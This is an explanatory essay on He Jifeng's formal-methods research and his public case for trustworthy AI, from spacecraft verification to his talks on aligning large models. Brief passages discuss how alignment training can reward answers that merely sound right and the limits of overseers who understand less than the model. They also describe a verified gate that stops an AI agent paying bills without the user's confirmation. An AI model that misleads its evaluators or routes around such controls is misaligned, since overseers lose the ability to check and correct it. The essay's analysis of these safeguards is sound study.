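Engineers could often specify exactly what they wanted. They defined "stable" with a formula that sets limits on the spacecraft's angles and on how fast they change. They could also describe the machine itself with equations from physics, which can make a full proof possible. *Mars 2.0* (2024), which presents a separate set of tools, includes a full proof that a lunar lander's speed will stay close to the intended value if the lander starts its slow descent within a reasonable range of conditions. This result has the form of one of Hoare and He's designs, with the starting range as the precondition.

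The programs are also fairly small and regular. Zhang and colleagues say typical embedded projects have 5,000 to 50,000 lines of code. In the template, the calculations within a cycle contain no loops, so the endless loop that caused problems for the early theory can't occur there.

Readable code made the errors easier to correct. When the spacecraft update failed three checks, the team could trace two failures to the old hardware address and the third to the variable that the program used too early. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, there is usually no line of code to correct, so its developers have to retrain and retest it. Branch coverage is little help either, because a typical image network runs the same code for every picture. Testing one photograph can cover nearly all of that code without showing how the network will respond to the next one.

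## His public case for trustworthy AI and his advisory work in Shanghai

He Jifeng began arguing for trustworthy AI while his group was still building tools for spacecraft and trains. *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报, 2026), in *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”*, reports that he proposed the idea of "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) as early as 2017. The newspaper gave that date nine years later, and the phrase does not appear in the NSFC review that he and seven co-authors submitted in February 2018. But the review does call for a new field at the intersection of trustworthy software and AI, so he plausibly had the idea by 2017, though he may not have used the name yet.

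### Combining proof with data

In 2018, before chatbots became an issue, He Jifeng and colleagues proposed a ten-year programme to serve industrial automation and robots. They wanted to combine formal methods with methods that learn from data, develop a theory of how to measure the trustworthiness of software that learns, and adapt software engineering to such programs.

They name the combination as a problem without proposing a solution, but the speed limiter from earlier shows one simple way to do it. Suppose a neural network, trained on recordings of good drivers, chooses the van's speed and passes it to the program v := min(v, 80). Nobody has to verify the network, because the proof about the limiter covers any number the network can produce. The program will never set the speed above 80, but it could still set it to 60 in a street full of children, which only better training or a better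 specification can help prevent.

The earlier research plan had already applied both kinds of method to online payments. Researchers built formal models of payment systems to find weak points and analysed customers' behaviour to detect fraud. According to He Jifeng and colleagues, the behaviour analysis served more than 400 million users of the Chinese payment service Alipay. Over 96% of transactions went straight through, and losses were 0.9 yuan for every 100,000. A low failure rate is a reasonable substitute for proof in payments, because a company can refund the customer and treat the loss as a business cost, but it is a poor substitute on railways, where a refund can't make up for a collision.

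He Jifeng and colleagues also wanted the programme to cover software that joins people, computers and physical things (人机物融合). Since about 2006, engineers had been studying "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls machinery through sensors and motors, but they had usually treated people as users outside the system. A human-cyber-physical system, such as a partly automated railway, includes people among the parts that have to work.

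This makes specifications harder to write. If a van hands control back to its driver when its sensors fail, a proof that it will stop in time needs an assumption about how quickly the driver reacts. At 80 km/h the van covers about 22 metres a second, so if the proof assumes one second and the driver takes two and a half, the van travels 33 metres further than the proof allows for. In the notation of Hoare and He, the assumption about the driver is part of the precondition, and no one can prove that a tired driver will meet it.

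The NSFC's current research plan on intelligent software covers this kind of system. Its subject and some of its wording match the 2018 proposal, but that doesn't show that the proposal caused the plan, since many Chinese researchers were working on the same problems.

### The committee and its eight objectives

On 2 July 2019, Shanghai set up an expert advisory committee on the security of its AI industry and made He Jifeng its director. The official announcement, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), describes the committee as an outgrowth of the city's existing strategic advisory committee on AI. Its members came from universities, research institutes and companies. The deputy director was Jiang Changjun, then president of Donghua University, whose research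 on online finance the NSFC review cites. A Shanghai institute for the network security industry provided the secretariat and handled daily business.

At the founding meeting, Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, asked the committee to do long-term planning, evaluate major projects, work on security in important applications, and research new topics. None of these tasks gives it the power to license AI systems, inspect companies or fine anyone. Its members could still have real influence through their project evaluations if officials follow their advice when allocating money, but the officials make the decisions.

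The committee began with two public acts. He announced a worldwide call for papers and practical cases on AI security, with the results due at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The committee also issued an initiative with eight objectives:

- facing the future
- putting people first
- clear responsibilities
- privacy protection
- fair algorithms
- transparent supervision
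- peaceful use
- open cooperation

This is much broader than the previous year's definition of trustworthy software, which required only expected behaviour and continued service. Some of the objectives are not properties of a program. "Clear responsibilities" is mainly a matter for contracts and courts. Analysing code cannot establish peaceful use either, because the same route-planning software can guide a delivery drone or a weapon.

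The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but the English announcement translates it as "security" throughout. This makes the committee sound more like a cybersecurity body than the eight objectives suggest. *Anquan* applies, for example, whether a self-driving car misses a stop sign because of heavy rain or because somebody has put a carefully designed sticker on the sign.

But accidents and attacks require different evidence. Suppose a network gets one image in ten billion wrong, and the car's camera takes ten images a second. If the bad images turn up at random, one will appear about every 32 years, but an attacker who has found one can show it to the car repeatedly. Testing on random images may therefore give good evidence about accidents and almost none about attacks. A proof that covers every image in a set works for both, because it holds however the image was chosen.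 This is a good reason for someone with He's background to treat *anquan* as a single problem. The proof doesn't cover images outside the set, though, and attackers look for those.

### Fairness and privacy as specifications

Two years after the Shanghai initiative, a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published a similarly broad account of trustworthy AI with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. Their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues, and also calls for privacy protection and clear responsibilities. Its recommendations include new laws, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Insurance in particular reflects a different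 way of thinking from He's definition of trustworthy software, because an insurer expects some failures and arranges for someone to pay for them.

The wider aims are not all beyond the reach of mathematics. CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for all such pairs and every set S of possible results

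Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. When ε is small, someone who sees the result learns very little about that person.

An old trick from opinion surveys satisfies the definition. The interviewer asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat says "yes" three quarters of the time and an honest taxpayer a quarter of the time, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that someone cheated, but the researcher can still estimate how many people did. If 35% say "yes", about 20% have cheated.

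Fairness is harder to specify. A bank could require its lending network to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in sex. Verifiers can check this on a small network by comparing two copies of it. But a network that never receives the applicant's sex passes automatically, and it may still turn down most women by marking down part-time work. The bank could instead require equal approval rates. Suppose that 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay their loans. A network that approved exactly those applicants would break the rule, and the bank could comply only by refusing some people who would repay or lending to some who wouldn't. Verifiers can prove that equal approval rates conflict with accurate lending in this case, but people have to choose between them.

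He Jifeng's definition of trustworthy software depends on what people expect, which could include fairness from a lender. But it gives no way to decide between people who expect different things, as a bank and an applicant it has rejected may. This problem is less likely to arise with an oven, because its maker and owner want much the same thing from it.

Other Chinese software researchers have concluded that the older concept is too narrow for AI. In *可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践*, Li Gongyuan, Liu Bohan and colleagues at Nanjing University examined 34 reviews published before March 2022 and found 21 qualities that researchers connect with trustworthy AI. Most of the work dealt with privacy and *anquan*. The 21 qualities are hard to use as a specification because improving one may damage another. Adding noise to protect privacy, for example, usually makes a model less accurate.

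### Large models and the golden headband

He Jifeng spoke at the Bund Conference in Shanghai on 7 September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's public release. The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (文汇报, 2023) reported that he compared life since the release to living in a dark jungle with dangers hidden on every side. He said large models differed from earlier AI because they showed signs of general intelligence and were spreading into every part of work and life.

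He described the loss of privacy in more detail than any other danger. It could happen while developers trained a model or while people used it, and users might have to give up either their privacy or the service. Differential privacy can limit what a model reveals about any one person in its training data, but it does little for someone who types their medical history into a chatbot, because the chatbot needs the history to answer.

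In the newspaper's account, his remedy was alignment, which he defined as making a system's goals agree with human values, so that the system meets its designers' interests and expectations and has no unexpected harmful effects. He and his co-authors had used the same word for "expectations" (预期) in their 2018 definition of trustworthy software. But that definition required software to "always" meet people's expectations, while the 2023 one referred to designers' expectations and omitted "always". The shift from people to designers matters for his own example, because a designer who profits from personal data may be content with a system that collects it.

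He described two reward-based ways of aligning a model. In one, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In the other, the developers write principles and an AI system uses them to produce a first ranking of the answers, which saves a lot of human labour. He added that the people doing the training also had to align their methods with human values.

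Neither technique provides a proof of what a model will do. If training reduced harmful answers to one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give a thousand harmful answers daily. Written principles are more like a specification, but the model still has to interpret an instruction such as "be honest". Human judges may also reward an answer that sounds right over one that is right.

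He compared a large model to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, and alignment to the spell that keeps him in order. When Sun Wukong's master, the monk Tang Sanzang, recites the spell, a golden band around Sun Wukong's head tightens until he obeys. The comparison is a good one because it includes the main difficulty, which is that a control can work perfectly even when the person using it understands the situation less well than the one he controls. In one of the novel's best-known episodes, a demon disguises herself as a harmless human three times. Sun Wukong sees through her and strikes her down, but the monk sees only dead villagers, so he punishes Sun Wukong with the spell and sends him away.

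### Building safety in early

Three years later, He gave more weight to that person's understanding. At the World Laureates Forum on 30 October 2026, he also returned to formal methods. *Science and Technology Daily* reports his view that trustworthiness must be part of the whole development process, and that developers should use formal methods together with alignment to put safety mechanisms in place early.

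For control software, the advice is sound. The team that checked the spacecraft update found its defects before anyone had built a prototype. It is less clear what "early" can mean for a large model, because developers often learn what the model can do only after training it. But they can decide in advance what it may do to the outside world. If an AI agent pays bills for its user, for example, its developers can put an ordinary program between the agent and the bank that blocks any payment above 500 yuan unless the user has confirmed it. This rule is as exact as the oven's door rule, and the developers can prove that it holds whatever the agent does, provided that the agent has no other route to the bank and can't press the confirmation button itself.

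The newspaper's reporter, Wang Chun, goes further, writing in his own voice that AI based on statistical prediction can never be 100% accurate and that future systems may need the laws of physics and logic as a new foundation. His claim about accuracy is too sweeping for every property of every network. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks also learned from data, and the proofs about them cover every input within the stated ranges. His claim is much more convincing for open-ended questions.

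He also said at the forum that AI should never be a black box. According to 羊城派, he asked for systems that people can explain, verify and trace. These are separate demands, since an engineer may be able to prove that a network never gives certain bad advice without being able to explain how it chooses among good advice. Tracing requires records, such as which version of a model approved a payment and who had changed its settings, so that investigators can establish responsibility. He connected this with misuse, which he expects to do more damage as AI becomes more capable. Records help after the damage is done and may deter some people, but they won't stop an attacker whom the authorities can't reach.

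The rule about black boxes is more practical if read to mean that the less anyone can explain or verify a system, the less it should be allowed to do unsupervised. Taken literally, it would exclude today's large language models, since no one can fully explain how they arrive at an answer. Under the more practical reading, the bill-paying agent could remain a black box as long as people could explain and verify the program between it and the bank.

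Much of the talk was about the people who supervise AI. He argued that AI carries out tasks well but has trouble defining a real research problem or spotting hidden defects, and that the quality of its output depends on how deeply people understand the subject. His claim about defects now looks too pessimistic, because Axiom's agents exposed a flaw in a published proof, although they had Lean to check their work.

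His warning is stronger where no such checker exists. He said that people without a solid grounding are easily misled by AI output that reads smoothly but contains mistakes. He wants students to learn basic principles as an "inner yardstick" for judging AI's work, and to practise on deliberately planted faults. For example, a teacher might give students the speed limiter that subtracts 10 and some tests it passes, then ask whether the van is safe.

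Planted faults can also show how good a reviewer is. Suppose a teacher hides 20 faults in a large program written by AI, and a student finds 15 of them, along with six faults that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the student has found about three quarters of the real ones too, so there were about eight and two remain. This estimate of the remaining faults is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if the AI's own mistakes are harder to see than the teacher's, which is the case He Jifeng was warning about with fluent AI writing.
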